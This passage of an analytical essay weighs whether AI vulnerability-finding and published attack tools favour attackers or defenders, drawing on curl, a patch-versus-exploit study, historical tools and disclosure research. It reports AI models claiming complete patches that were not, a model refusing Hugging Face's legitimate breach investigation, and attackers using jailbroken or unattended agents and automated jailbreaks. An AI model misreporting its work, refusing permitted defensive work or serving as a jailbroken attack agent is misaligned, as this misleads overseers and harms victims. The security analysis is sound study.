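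Stenberg has considered leaving the programme if the findings stay this trivial, but an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner also found one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. It was a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory it has already given up. A malicious server could in principle have used it to run code on a victim's machine, though Stenberg thinks a crash is far more likely. The team still rated the flaw as high severity, and would have missed it by refusing all such reports. Stenberg also assumes that not asking for the scan would not have kept the 45 flaws secret, because someone else with a similar tool would have found them.

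The volume of reports has already changed how curl handles disclosure. Since 26 October 2026 the project has dealt with flaws of low and medium severity in public, and it keeps only the more serious ones private until a fix is ready. It hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and check the patches. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws, and sees no way to avoid it. Automated flaw-finding has thus left curl's users less protected while they wait for fixes, whether or not any particular attacker owns a scanner, because the maintainers had too much to repair and gave up some secrecy.

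The main difference between Firefox and curl is who searched for the flaws. Mozilla ran its own search and had paid engineers ready to handle the results, so it could pace the search to match how fast they could make repairs. Curl's maintainers cannot control the pace when the reports come from strangers. People who run flaw-finding tools on someone else's software would help more if they checked the results, left out the trivial ones and supplied tested patches.

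### The same AI systems as attackers and defenders

Much of the difficulty would disappear if AI systems could repair flaws as well as they find and exploit them. Heldt and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by having each system write an exploit for a flaw in one task and a patch for it in another. They scored the results with fixed-rule programs instead of the unreliable AI scorers that many red-teaming tools use.

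The first part of the study used five software environments whose flaws had no public description or fix, so the systems could not look up the answer. Four contained flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, and the fifth was a variant of a communication protocol that they had built. Seven AI systems had up to three hours for each task and could earn partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. A patch also had to keep the program working.

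Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments (0.50 against 0.33, and 0.38 against 0.32). Attack scores were higher in the other three, by wider margins. In two of those three, every system scored zero for repair, while attack scores averaged 0.19 and 0.33. In the third, attack scores averaged 0.60 and repair scores averaged 0.08.

The second part used 209 publicly known flaws in the way programs handle memory. Here a system either succeeded or failed, and Heldt and colleagues subtracted the attack successes *A* from the repair successes *R* on the same *n* flaws:

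$$\Delta = \frac{R-A}{n}$$

A positive result means that the system repaired more flaws than it attacked.

| AI model | Attack successes | Repair successes | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 |

GPT-5.5 repaired three more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex, which looks like the best model for defenders only because it was worse at attacking. A developer choosing a repair tool would do better to compare models' repair scores than the difference between their repair and attack scores. GPT-5.3-Codex's positive difference is also uncertain. After Heldt and colleagues accounted for many of the flaws coming from the same projects, its plausible range was −1.8 to +15.1 points, which includes zero. The ranges for the other two models stayed below zero.

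Results also depended on the kind of flaw. Opus 4.7 successfully attacked all 20 use-after-free flaws but repaired only 11. The serious flaw in curl was also a use-after-free flaw.

### Patches that stop one exploit

A success in the table means less than it may seem to. An attack counted if it reproduced the flaw's visible symptoms, such as a crash. Systems also received a description of the crash beforehand, so the task was much easier than taking over a well-defended machine. A repair counted if the patched program could be built and no longer showed the symptoms, even if another exploit would still work.

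In the five non-public environments, Heldt and colleagues found that after the original exploit had failed, another one worked in 92 of the 524 test intervals, or about 18%. Many intervals came from the same work session, so they are not independent trials. Still, the finding means that a maintainer who tests a patch only against the exploit in the original report can approve a fix that leaves the flaw open.

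In a further experiment, the defending system changed the code and the attacking system could read the patch before it tried again, much as an outsider can with open-source software. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but the rules also gave it the win when the patch failed to build or broke the program. Heldt and colleagues reviewed the patch in detail in only five rounds. The result therefore shows that the defender very rarely produced a complete repair, not that the attacker found a way around 115 good ones.

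The systems also assessed their own work poorly. In the non-public tasks, systems reported a complete repair in 12 cases with a known score, but 9 of those patches earned less than full marks. Maintainers therefore cannot rely on an AI system's report that its patch works, and a person or a reliable set of tests still has to check it. The experience at curl supports this conclusion.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

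The researchers chose software they knew well, so that they could verify the flaws and repairs, and AI systems that had done well in earlier security tests. Neither was a random sample, so the finding that attack scores led in three of five environments applies only to those five. A different selection could easily have reversed it. Repair scores led in two further environments, which tested weaknesses in cryptography.

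The researchers scored attack and repair by different rules, so an attack score of 0.6 and a repair score of 0.3 do not mean that attacking is twice as easy. Some of the difference in the rules reflects the real jobs, because a maintainer, unlike an attacker, has to keep the program working for its users. A test that scored both roles by the same rules would measure the AI systems more fairly but would leave out part of what makes repair difficult.

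Averages also hide large differences between systems. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair in the non-public environments, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 0.59 for attack, nearly matching Opus 5, and had the highest repair score of the seven systems at 0.32. An attacker may therefore lose little by using a downloadable model instead of a leading commercial one, and a maintainer with no budget has access to the same model.

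Finally, all the systems worked without human help, so the study does not measure how much faster an experienced maintainer repairs a flaw when using AI. What happened at Mozilla was closer to a maintainer working with AI.

### Will more searching eventually favour defenders?

Even if automated flaw-finding helps attackers now, it might help defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made an argument of this kind in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), which examines how the ease of attacking relative to defending changes as both sides invest more. For attacks that exploit software flaws, their model suggests that growing investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

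A simpler model than theirs is enough to explain why. Suppose a program has *N* flaws and each side independently finds a share *x* of them. Defenders repair a share *r* of the flaws they find, and get the repair to users before anyone attacks. The number of flaws that attackers know and can still use is then

$$U = N\,x\,(1-rx)$$

The first *x* stands for what attackers find, and the term in brackets stands for what defenders have not yet repaired. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws.

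| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

Defenders miss most of the flaws that attackers find when both sides search a little, but they find almost all of them when both search thoroughly. If defenders repair everything they find in time, the number of flaws attackers can use rises until each side finds half of all flaws, then falls to zero. If defenders repair only half of what they find, the number never falls, so in this model more searching eventually helps them only if they can repair more than half in time.

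The model assumes that the two sides search independently, which is probably wrong. Stenberg notes that different people now send curl very detailed duplicate reports, apparently because they use similar AI tools. If attackers use those tools too, they will tend to find flaws that defenders already know about. This helps a project that repairs flaws quickly, but not one with a long backlog.

The argument also depends on software having a limited number of flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, says "The defects are finite" and claims that defenders can now find them all. According to Mozilla, attackers used to have an advantage when only skilled people could find a flaw, because they could spend months searching for one while defenders had to cover the whole program. That advantage shrinks once machines can find such flaws easily. Mozilla had also seen no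 flaw that an excellent human researcher could not have found, which counts against the idea that each new model will uncover endless new kinds of flaws.

Any version of a program contains a finite number of flaws, but developers keep changing the program. Curl's developers made 525 changes to the code in the 70 days before release 8.22.0, Stenberg reports in *25 years on Apple computers* (2026), and he says that repairs and new features add new flaws. If developers introduce *g* flaws and remove a fraction *k* of the existing ones each month, the number of flaws settles at *g/k*, not zero. With ten new flaws a month and a fifth of the existing ones removed, about fifty remain. Mozilla warns that AI-written code might become too complex for people to understand, in which case the number and difficulty of flaws could grow as fast as the ability to find them.

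It is also hard to tell when few flaws remain, because a scan that finds little reflects the limits of that search at least as much as the state of the code. Mythos Preview's first scan of curl found only one flaw, of low severity, but dozens of confirmed vulnerabilities followed within the year, including the serious use-after-free. Recent changes to the code may have introduced some of them but are unlikely to account for them all.

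Developers can influence both *g* and *k*. Mozilla intends to scan each change as it enters the code, which would catch some flaws before any user or attacker receives them. Mozilla can also remove a whole class of flaws at once. After several researchers escaped the sandbox by the same general method, Mozilla changed the browser's design to block it, and the AI system later tried that method many times without success.

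Happe and colleagues likewise expect AI agents to favour attackers in the short term and think they may help defenders in the long run. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, is an attempt to shorten the period in which attackers have the advantage, and Landolt and colleagues have modelled how the timing of a release affects that period. But a head start in finding flaws helps only those who can also deliver repairs. Curl runs in printers, game consoles and kitchen equipment as well as in servers, and many of those devices will get a patched version only if the manufacturer supplies one. Where the manufacturer no longer supplies patches, *r* is zero, and finding more flaws in the old version helps only attackers.

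## What happens after an attack tool is released?

OpenAI did not release GPT-Red, but many people who build attack tools publish them for anyone to use. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes a free framework for attacking AI models automatically and defends its release. It argues that defenders need such tools to stay ahead of attackers, and that if researchers stopped publishing them, security would stagnate until only malicious people had sophisticated tools.

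Capital One, an American bank, gave a similar reason in July 2026 for releasing VulnHunter, an AI tool that searches source code for vulnerabilities. According to *Announcing VulnHunter* (2026), advanced attack capability will soon be cheap enough for almost any adversary. Companies also build on the same open-source components, so one flaw can expose thousands of them at once. The bank wants tools for finding such flaws to be as widely available as the code that contains them.

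Advocates of release usually argue that defenders who could never have built the tool get it for free, that publicity forces vendors to fix flaws in their products, and that attackers would have had the capability anyway.

VulnHunter supports the claim about defenders fairly well. It starts at the points where an outsider can send data into a program, follows the data through the code, and tries to disprove each finding before reporting it with a proposed fix. The code's owner can apply that fix, while an outsider usually can't read the code of a private program. This advantage is much smaller for open-source software, because everyone can read the code. The tool needs Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model, so it is not free to run. Capital One reports fixing vulnerabilities across thousands of its own code repositories, but gives no count of the vulnerabilities or the false alarms.

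The AVISE results complicate the claim that attackers already have everything. Lempinen and colleagues took 25 scripted conversations from published work on jailbreaks and tried them on nine open-weight models. By their own manual check, the scripts drew harmful content in 19 of 225 attempts. When a second language model adapted each message to the conversation, the number rose to 108. An attacker could have found the scripts in the earlier paper, but the automated version worked more than five times as often. The gain matters little against these nine models, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. It would matter more against a product that the attacker can use but not modify.

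Lempinen and colleagues also do not discuss sharing a tool privately with people its maker has vetted, an option between publishing it and leaving defenders without it. Their only safeguard is to ask users to follow coordinated disclosure, and an attacker would ignore the request.

Publicity about an attack does not always give the vendor useful information, either. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports on an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, with an 85% success rate. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the paper describing the agent, argued that the techniques were already public, though he accepted that the agent lets less skilled people combine them. The paper printed some of the harmful outputs word for word. Dheekonda had not coordinated with Meta beforehand or checked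 whether later versions of the model resisted the attacks.

### SATAN and Metasploit

People made the same arguments long before AI agents. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for well-known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Newspapers compared the release to handing out weapons, and Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics in the row that followed. Defenders had some warning. CERT, a US centre that coordinates responses to break-ins, published a list of the flaws SATAN would look for, and a team at the US Department of Energy released Courtney, a program that detected its scans.

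Nobody recorded the wave of break-ins that critics predicted would follow SATAN's release. Few organisations in 1995 could have told whether an intruder had used it, so this is weak evidence that it did no harm. The evidence that it did much good is also weak. In late 1996 Farmer scanned about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers. He judged that well over half had serious weaknesses, although SATAN had been available for free for more than a year and a half.

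SATAN only found weaknesses, whereas Metasploit, which H. D. Moore started in 2003, also lets its user exploit them. This is useful in defence because an administrator can run an exploit against a patched machine to see whether the patch works, rather than rely on the vendor's word. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and kept a free version, which became a standard tool for professional testers.

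Attackers also use Metasploit, and more than twenty years after its release, it still saves them from writing similar tools themselves. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, examined a campaign in early 2026 by an intruder who entered company networks through their FortiGate firewalls. The intruder's notes included plans to use Meterpreter, the part of Metasploit that controls a machine after a break-in.

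*From Defense to Offense*, by Hilt and Zahravi, describes how attackers reuse published red-team tools. Some run the tool unchanged. If security products already recognise a well-known tool, attackers may wrap it in a new delivery program, or use its code as a template and rewrite the parts that those products detect. Even APT41, a hacking group that researchers link to the Chinese state, used a published tool that passes commands through Google Sheets and Google Drive.

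This weakens the argument that attackers would have such tools anyway. APT41 could surely have written such a tool, but it took the free one. A published tool saves even expert attackers the time of building their own. However, defenders can study a published tool and learn to recognise it, which they cannot do with one that a state agency wrote in secret.

### What the measures against Cobalt Strike achieved

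Raphael Mudge released Cobalt Strike in 2012 as a commercial program that imitates an intruder already inside a network. It places a small program on a captured machine, where it runs commands sent from the tester's server. The maker sold licences only to customers it had checked, but criminals cracked the copy protection and shared pirated versions. By the early 2020s, many ransomware gangs were using them.

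In November 2022 Google published 165 rules for detecting the older versions of the attack tool Cobalt Strike that criminals tended to use, while trying to avoid disrupting customers who used the current version. In 2023 Microsoft, the tool's vendor Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health industry, obtained a US court order that let them disrupt the servers behind pirated copies. In June 2024, in Operation Morpheus, police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week.

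In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of its Cobalt Strike tool it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. The figure comes from Fortra itself and cannot include copies that criminals had learned to hide. It also does not show that intrusions fell. Microsoft had reported in 2022 that some attackers were already moving to Sliver, a free open-source tool with much the same purpose.

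I still count these measures as a partial success, because criminals who have to learn a new tool lose time and make mistakes. But the campaign depended on conditions that a typical open-source release lacks. Fortra owned the copyright, which gave it and Microsoft a legal claim against people running pirated copies. A maker who publishes a tool under an open-source licence has given everyone permission to copy it.

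### Attacks before and after publication

The histories of individual tools don't show how much publication itself contributes to attacks, but several researchers have measured what happens when a flaw, or an exploit for it, becomes public.

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. They used records that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. They matched malicious files to the flaws they exploited and checked when each file had first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to have been used that early. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

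Disclosure very probably caused some of this huge increase by telling many more people about the flaw. It may also have led the original attackers to use the flaw more freely, since they no longer had to be sparing to keep it secret. Bilge and Dumitras had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Their figures also count attacks, not successful break-ins. Break-ins may have risen much less, because after disclosure a growing share of the targets had a patch or an antivirus program that recognised the file.

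Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra came closer to a fair comparison in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011). Using security alerts from 960 client organisations of a US security company, they compared flaws that the finder published immediately with flaws first reported privately. After immediate disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more of the organisations. The total number of attacks was slightly lower, however, perhaps because defenders also learned about the flaw sooner and blocked attacks that would otherwise have continued.

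However, the finders chose how to disclose, and those who publish at once may find different kinds of flaws from those who wait. Ransbotham and Mitra could adjust for some of these differences but not all. Their result is evidence against the view that immediate disclosure simply multiplies attacks, but it gives little support to the idea that disclosure is harmless.

There is better evidence that publicity pushes vendors to fix flaws, at least where a vendor exists and can write a patch. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that disclosure made a vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

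The security company Kenna Security and the research firm Cyentia Institute studied published exploit code in their series *Prioritization to Prediction*, which began in 2018. About 23% of the flaws in their data had public exploit code, and attackers had exploited about 2% of all the flaws. Flaws with public exploit code were seven times as likely to have been exploited as flaws without it.

People write exploits for flaws that look worth exploiting, and attackers prefer the same flaws, so publishing the code does not necessarily make an attack seven times as likely. To see how much this could matter, suppose there are 1,000 flaws, 100 of them in widely used software. Attackers exploit 20 of those 100 and none of the rest, whether or not exploit code is public.

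| | Exploit code is public | No public exploit code |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in widely used software | 70 | 30 |
| Other flaws | 160 | 740 |
| Flaws that attackers exploit | 14 | 6 |
| Share that attackers exploit | 6.1% | 0.8% |

In this example, flaws with public code are almost eight times as likely to be attacked, even though publication has no effect. The real effect is surely greater than zero, since attackers demonstrably copy published exploits, but we cannot infer its size from the sevenfold difference.

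A later volume of the series, from 2021, is more useful because it covers timing. Attackers tended to gain several weeks on defenders when exploit code came out before the patch. This is also a correlation, but it is easy to explain because people cannot install a patch that does not exist yet. The finding supports the usual practice in coordinated disclosure of holding back an exploit until users have had time to update.

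None of these studies measured the release of a general attack tool. An exploit for one flaw becomes less useful as people install the patch, but an offensive agent does not depend on any particular flaw, so waiting for a patch cannot make its release safe.

### HexStrike-AI and the FortiGate attacker

HexStrike-AI came out in 2025 as an open-source framework for red teams. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*, it connects AI agents to more than 150 existing security tools and turns a vague instruction into a sequence of technical steps. It mostly adds coordination, which would save time for people who already knew how to use those tools and might let others get results that used to require training.

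Three flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that many companies use to manage access to their networks, became public on 26 August 2025. Within days, the security company Check Point warned that people on underground channels had been discussing how to attack the flaws with HexStrike-AI within hours of the tool's release, according to Press Portal's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025).

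The evidence consisted of forum posts, although several headlines reported that the tool had been abused. People on criminal forums exaggerate, sometimes because they have something to sell. The posts show that criminals noticed the tool very quickly, but not that anyone used it to break into a NetScaler device.

Better evidence of use came later, when Assured (2026) reported that the FortiGate attacker was using HexStrike in December 2025. Within eight weeks the attacker had moved to ARXON, a custom system that sent information about the victim's network to models such as DeepSeek and Claude and received written attack plans. The attacker also used AI models to help write code.

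It is unclear from the public record how much difference the release made. The attacker built a replacement in two months, which could mean that it made little, but working with HexStrike may have taught the attacker what to build. Either way, an attacker's need for a particular published tool can be brief, so withdrawing a tool some months after release may achieve nothing.

The same campaign involved a second open-source tool, CyberStrikeAI, which combines over 100 security tools with an AI engine. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* assesses that the developer, who is based in China, has some ties to the Chinese government. SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* reports that Team Cymru saw the tool running at 21 internet addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026. One of those addresses had communicated with FortiGate devices that the attacker had breached.

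The Hacker News (2026) presented this as evidence that the attacker had carried out the attacks with CyberStrikeAI. It is good evidence that the attacker had the tool, and probably used it, but network traffic does not show which steps the tool performed or what the people at the other 20 addresses were doing. Some of them may have been testing systems with the owner's consent.

AWS found that, once inside the victims' networks, the attacker followed a standard routine using well-known open-source programs such as Meterpreter. Any estimate of what the AI tools added therefore has to exclude what these programs already offered.

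### The attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance

In July 2026 an intruder left three folders on a Hong Kong server open to the internet. The folders held 585 files, including exploits, stolen credentials and an AI agent's logs. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko, 2026) uses these files to reconstruct an intrusion that was still in progress.

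Hermes is a general assistant that people install to manage email and run errands, and its maker, Nous Research, did not build it for hacking. The intruder used a documented setting that lets Hermes run risky commands without a person's approval. Hermes ran on a machine the intruder controlled, so no company was watching for misuse and nobody could close an account. The Hacker News' *Hacker Runs Hermes AI Agent Unattended for Post-Exploitation at Thai Finance Ministry* (2026) contrasts this with the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers had to trick Claude Code into helping and lost their accounts once Anthropic noticed.

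Surviving logs confirm that the intruder used the agent, Hermes, but its contribution was fairly modest. The intruder had already broken in, by an unidentified route, and had written scripts for particular machines in the ministry. Five log files show Hermes scanning for ways to gain higher privileges, listing files, and searching a folder that contained staff records going back to 2012. It used ordinary commands and LinPEAS, a free script that looks for weaknesses on Linux machines. The logs do not show it finding a new vulnerability or choosing the target, and no recovered file shows data leaving the network.

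Happe and colleagues say that someone used an open-source harness to hack the ministry autonomously. The files support a weaker claim, that a skilled person broke in and delegated the repetitive work. That still matters, because an intruder who doesn't have to approve each command can work on other victims in the meantime. But a person could have typed the same commands. The findings about the ministry also come from a single investigation, though several news outlets repeated them.

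Much of the other material on the server was old. The intruder had stored exploits for flaws from 2017 and 2021, including a Metasploit module for a web server that shipped with Windows Server 2003. The version of LinPEAS the intruder gave Hermes also checked for four Linux flaws that had become public only weeks earlier, though there is no evidence that any of the four gave the intruder access. Published attack knowledge evidently stays useful as long as someone runs the old software, and attackers also pick up new disclosures quickly.

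Two other cases involve Hermes. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran it with a DeepSeek model. The agent looked for targets, collected exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention, which is more independence than the Thai logs show. But the confirmed damage came from exploits the attacker carried out by hand.

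The other case, from November 2026, is the most worrying of the three. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) reports the security company SOCRadar's findings on a French-speaking attacker with little skill, who had trouble finding his own output files. Over nine days, he typed 1,801 plain-language orders to a Hermes agent modified to not refuse requests. The agent wrote the scanners and exploits and attacked more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. The attacker stole an insurer's customer database and 8.6 GB of files from local governments.

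The insurer had not patched a flaw from 2023, and exploits for it were public in Metasploit and 38 code repositories. The attacker had access to those exploits all along, but according to SOCRadar, he could not have carried out the operation without the agent. This is stronger evidence than the Thai case that an agent can replace missing skill, although it also rests on one company's reading of one attacker's server.

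These cases show the limits of withholding attack tools. The intruders took their agent from a project unrelated to security and combined it with attack programs that had been public for years. Withholding a new offensive agent would deny intruders only the capabilities that this combination lacks.

### Laws against attack tools

If makers cannot control a tool after release, governments might try to control who may make or distribute it. Germany did so in 2007 with section 202c of its criminal code, which makes it an offence to prepare for computer spying by producing, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such a crime. The penalty was originally up to one year in prison.

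The word "purpose" is difficult to apply because a scanner does the same thing for a criminal as for a tester. Researchers feared that a prosecutor would judge the program by what it could do. Some German developers took their tools offline or moved them abroad. Others worried that they could no longer teach or test without risking prosecution, while criminals, already breaking the law, had little reason to change.

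The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed complaints against the section in 2009, but its reasoning reassured many of the critics. The court reasoned that a program falls under the section only if its maker designed or altered it for crime, not merely because someone could misuse it. A tester who uses dual-use software with the owner's consent lacks the necessary criminal intent. This reading protects most honest researchers, but it also makes the section hard to apply to a tool like HexStrike-AI, whose maker presents it as a product for red teams.

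Export controls ran into a related problem. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty countries that coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods, extended those controls to software for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", and to the technology for developing it. They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

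Security researchers objected that the wording also covered much of their work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign product often has to send the vendor a working exploit to prove it, and under a strict reading that could require an export licence. International bug bounties and companies with security teams in several countries had the same problem. Happe and colleagues describe how researchers, bug-bounty platforms and large vendors campaigned against the rules between 2015 and 2017. The United States declined to adopt them as first written, and in December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

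Private restrictions can hinder defenders in a similar way. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. According to Happe and colleagues, the model's security safeguards made it refuse, and the company turned to an open-weight model. A filter can have trouble distinguishing the intruder's commands from a defender's analysis of them.

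Happe and colleagues want any future export controls to define the controlled tools narrowly, explicitly exempt research and involve security workers in the drafting. They also want researchers to put the attacking parts of their systems behind access controls. The original Wassenaar rules gave researchers a reason to publish openly instead, because the arrangement does not control software in the public domain. A researcher might have needed a licence to send an attack tool privately to one trusted colleague abroad, but not to publish it.

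## What does demonstrating an attack give adversaries that they lacked?

Researchers who withhold an attack tool usually still publish what it did, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. An attacker who reads their account cannot run the tool but may learn that the attack is possible, which approach works, what it costs and where to look for weaknesses.

A made-up example gives an idea of what each of these is worth. An attacker is wondering whether to have an AI agent search a program of 5,000 files for a flaw worth $20,000. Examining one file costs $2. The attacker guesses that there is one chance in ten that the program has a flaw the agent can find, and will pay for the search only if

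$$pV > C$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the flaw and *C* is the expected cost of the search. If the flaw exists, the agent will on average find it halfway through, after spending $5,000. If it doesn't, the attacker wastes $10,000.

| What the attacker knows | Expected cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, beyond the guess | $9,500 | $2,000 |
| The program has a flaw the agent can find | $5,000 | $20,000 |
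| Also the kind of flaw, which occurs only in a known tenth of the files | $500 | $20,000 |
| Also which file it is in | $2 | $20,000 |

Learning that an attack is possible persuades an attacker to start a search that would otherwise have looked like a waste of money. Knowing which file contains the flaw saves the most, because the attacker then needs none of the other information. Learning what the search costs matters mainly to attackers who would have guessed wrong. One who expected to pay $200 a file would never have begun, even knowing that the flaw was there.

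A demonstration that includes a working exploit gives adversaries more than the location of a flaw, because attackers who know the location can still fail to exploit it. On 21 October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, released patches for two flaws, revealing roughly where they were. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of non-working exploits then appeared online, and cites them as an example of the AI-written exploits that defenders now have to check.

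Knowing the approach saves an adversary the most work when the target is an AI model, because there is no file to find. Someone who has read that a model can mistake an attacker's text for its own earlier reasoning still needs wording that works. But a capable general model can try out wordings with little effort, as GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI let it practise on its target.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

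Whether a demonstration does more harm than good also depends on what defenders gain from it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine whether published research helps attackers or defenders more. They consider only effects on security, not other benefits of open science such as economic growth. A researcher could therefore accept that publishing a paper would make people less safe and still have reasons to publish it.

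The first factor in how much a publication helps attackers is counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would get the knowledge without it. They might discover it themselves, hear about it from other attackers, or read it in another paper. The more likely this is, the less the publication adds.

The benefit to attackers also depends on whether they can understand and use what they read. Some criminals never look at research, and others would not understand it. Those who do may still need money, equipment and considerable skill to carry out an attack, though some papers may contain everything required. Defensive research can help attackers too, because a description of a detection system can help them evade it.

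Both factors also apply to defenders. If a technology has one obvious misuse, defenders already know about it and a warning adds nothing. A warning is more useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and the publication identifies one of them.

Publishing an attack protects nobody unless a fix is available. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a small change would remove the weakness or it is part of how the system works, whether defenders can detect the attack, and how many more people will look for a solution because of the publication. They also consider how hard it is to spread the fix. A company can repair its own website for every visitor at once, but some repairs require millions of people to act.

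Their example of an attack without an easy fix comes from locks. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He conceded that the only simple way to fully prevent the attack was to give up master keys, and owners worldwide would have had to change their locks by hand. Software vendors, by contrast, can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically.

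The framework does not specify how much weight each factor should get, so two people could agree about every factor and still disagree about whether to publish. It does help them find out what they disagree about.

### The attackers who benefit most

Publishing an attack helps attackers most when they can use it but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Less skilled attackers cannot use the published attack, and more skilled ones would have discovered it anyway.

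Different parts of a publication help different attackers. Among attackers who don't already have the attack, a new scientific insight helps the most capable, who were close to finding it themselves. They need the code less because they could write it from the paper, but less skilled attackers do need it. The trained model is most useful to people who cannot afford to train one. A demonstration without code or a model therefore mostly helps the more capable of these attackers, at least until someone publishes a version that is easier to use.

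AI agents are changing which attackers benefit from a published demonstration. They let less skilled people use attacks that are already public. The French-speaking attacker whom SOCRadar investigated, for example, had access to public exploits but needed an agent to use them. Meanwhile, attackers whose agents can find flaws unaided no longer need other people's research. It is hard to say which change is happening faster, and so whether a typical demonstration now helps more attackers or fewer.

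### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard this and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. If ten laboratories can all produce a dangerous result, and each publishes because it is sure another would, all ten will publish, even if they would all have preferred that nobody did.

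This is a good rule for laboratories that might follow it. It is less convincing when the other publisher is outside the field and does not care about its norms, because a researcher who holds back then loses the credit and at best delays attackers a little.

Shevlane and Dafoe also set aside the argument that a paper adds only slightly to what is already public. That is harder to accept, because the field cannot withdraw earlier papers. But their rule keeps a long series of small additions from each passing as harmless.

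Lin and colleagues justified releasing ARTEMIS partly by pointing out that similar agents were already public. That case would change under Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, by which only how easily attackers could make such an agent themselves matters.

### GPT-2 and Grover

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released them in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security.

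Critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 also borrowed from software security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised the delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he released his own team's model, he wrote that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them.

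The students started from OpenAI's account of what GPT-2 was and could do, so their success is weaker evidence than it looks that adversaries would have had the capability anyway. It shows that a demonstration without the full model was enough for two capable people to rebuild it, but not how soon anyone would have built it if OpenAI had published nothing.

Grover is closer to an automated attack tool, because a team at the University of Washington built it specifically to generate fake news so that it could study the threat. The team published the code, gave the larger trained models to researchers who asked by email, and made those models public several months later. The team argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the attack.

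A model that writes fake articles can also help defenders detect them. But when Grover's developers filtered its articles through their detector, the ones that got through were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. A forger with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way before publishing them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make the detector freely available.

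Shevlane and Dafoe think openness suits AI research less than it suits software flaws, mainly because people often misuse AI against other people. In 2019 criminals tricked a company out of money by imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Software might detect the fake, but someone would have to monitor private calls to use it. Large platforms such as Facebook also employ many AI researchers, who would probably have made the relevant discoveries without outside help. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not measure misuse of GPT-2 or Grover.

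Attacks on AI models themselves only partly fit this comparison. The company that runs a chatbot can replace the model for all its customers at once, which is much easier than getting a curl patch into a printer. But prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and no one can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

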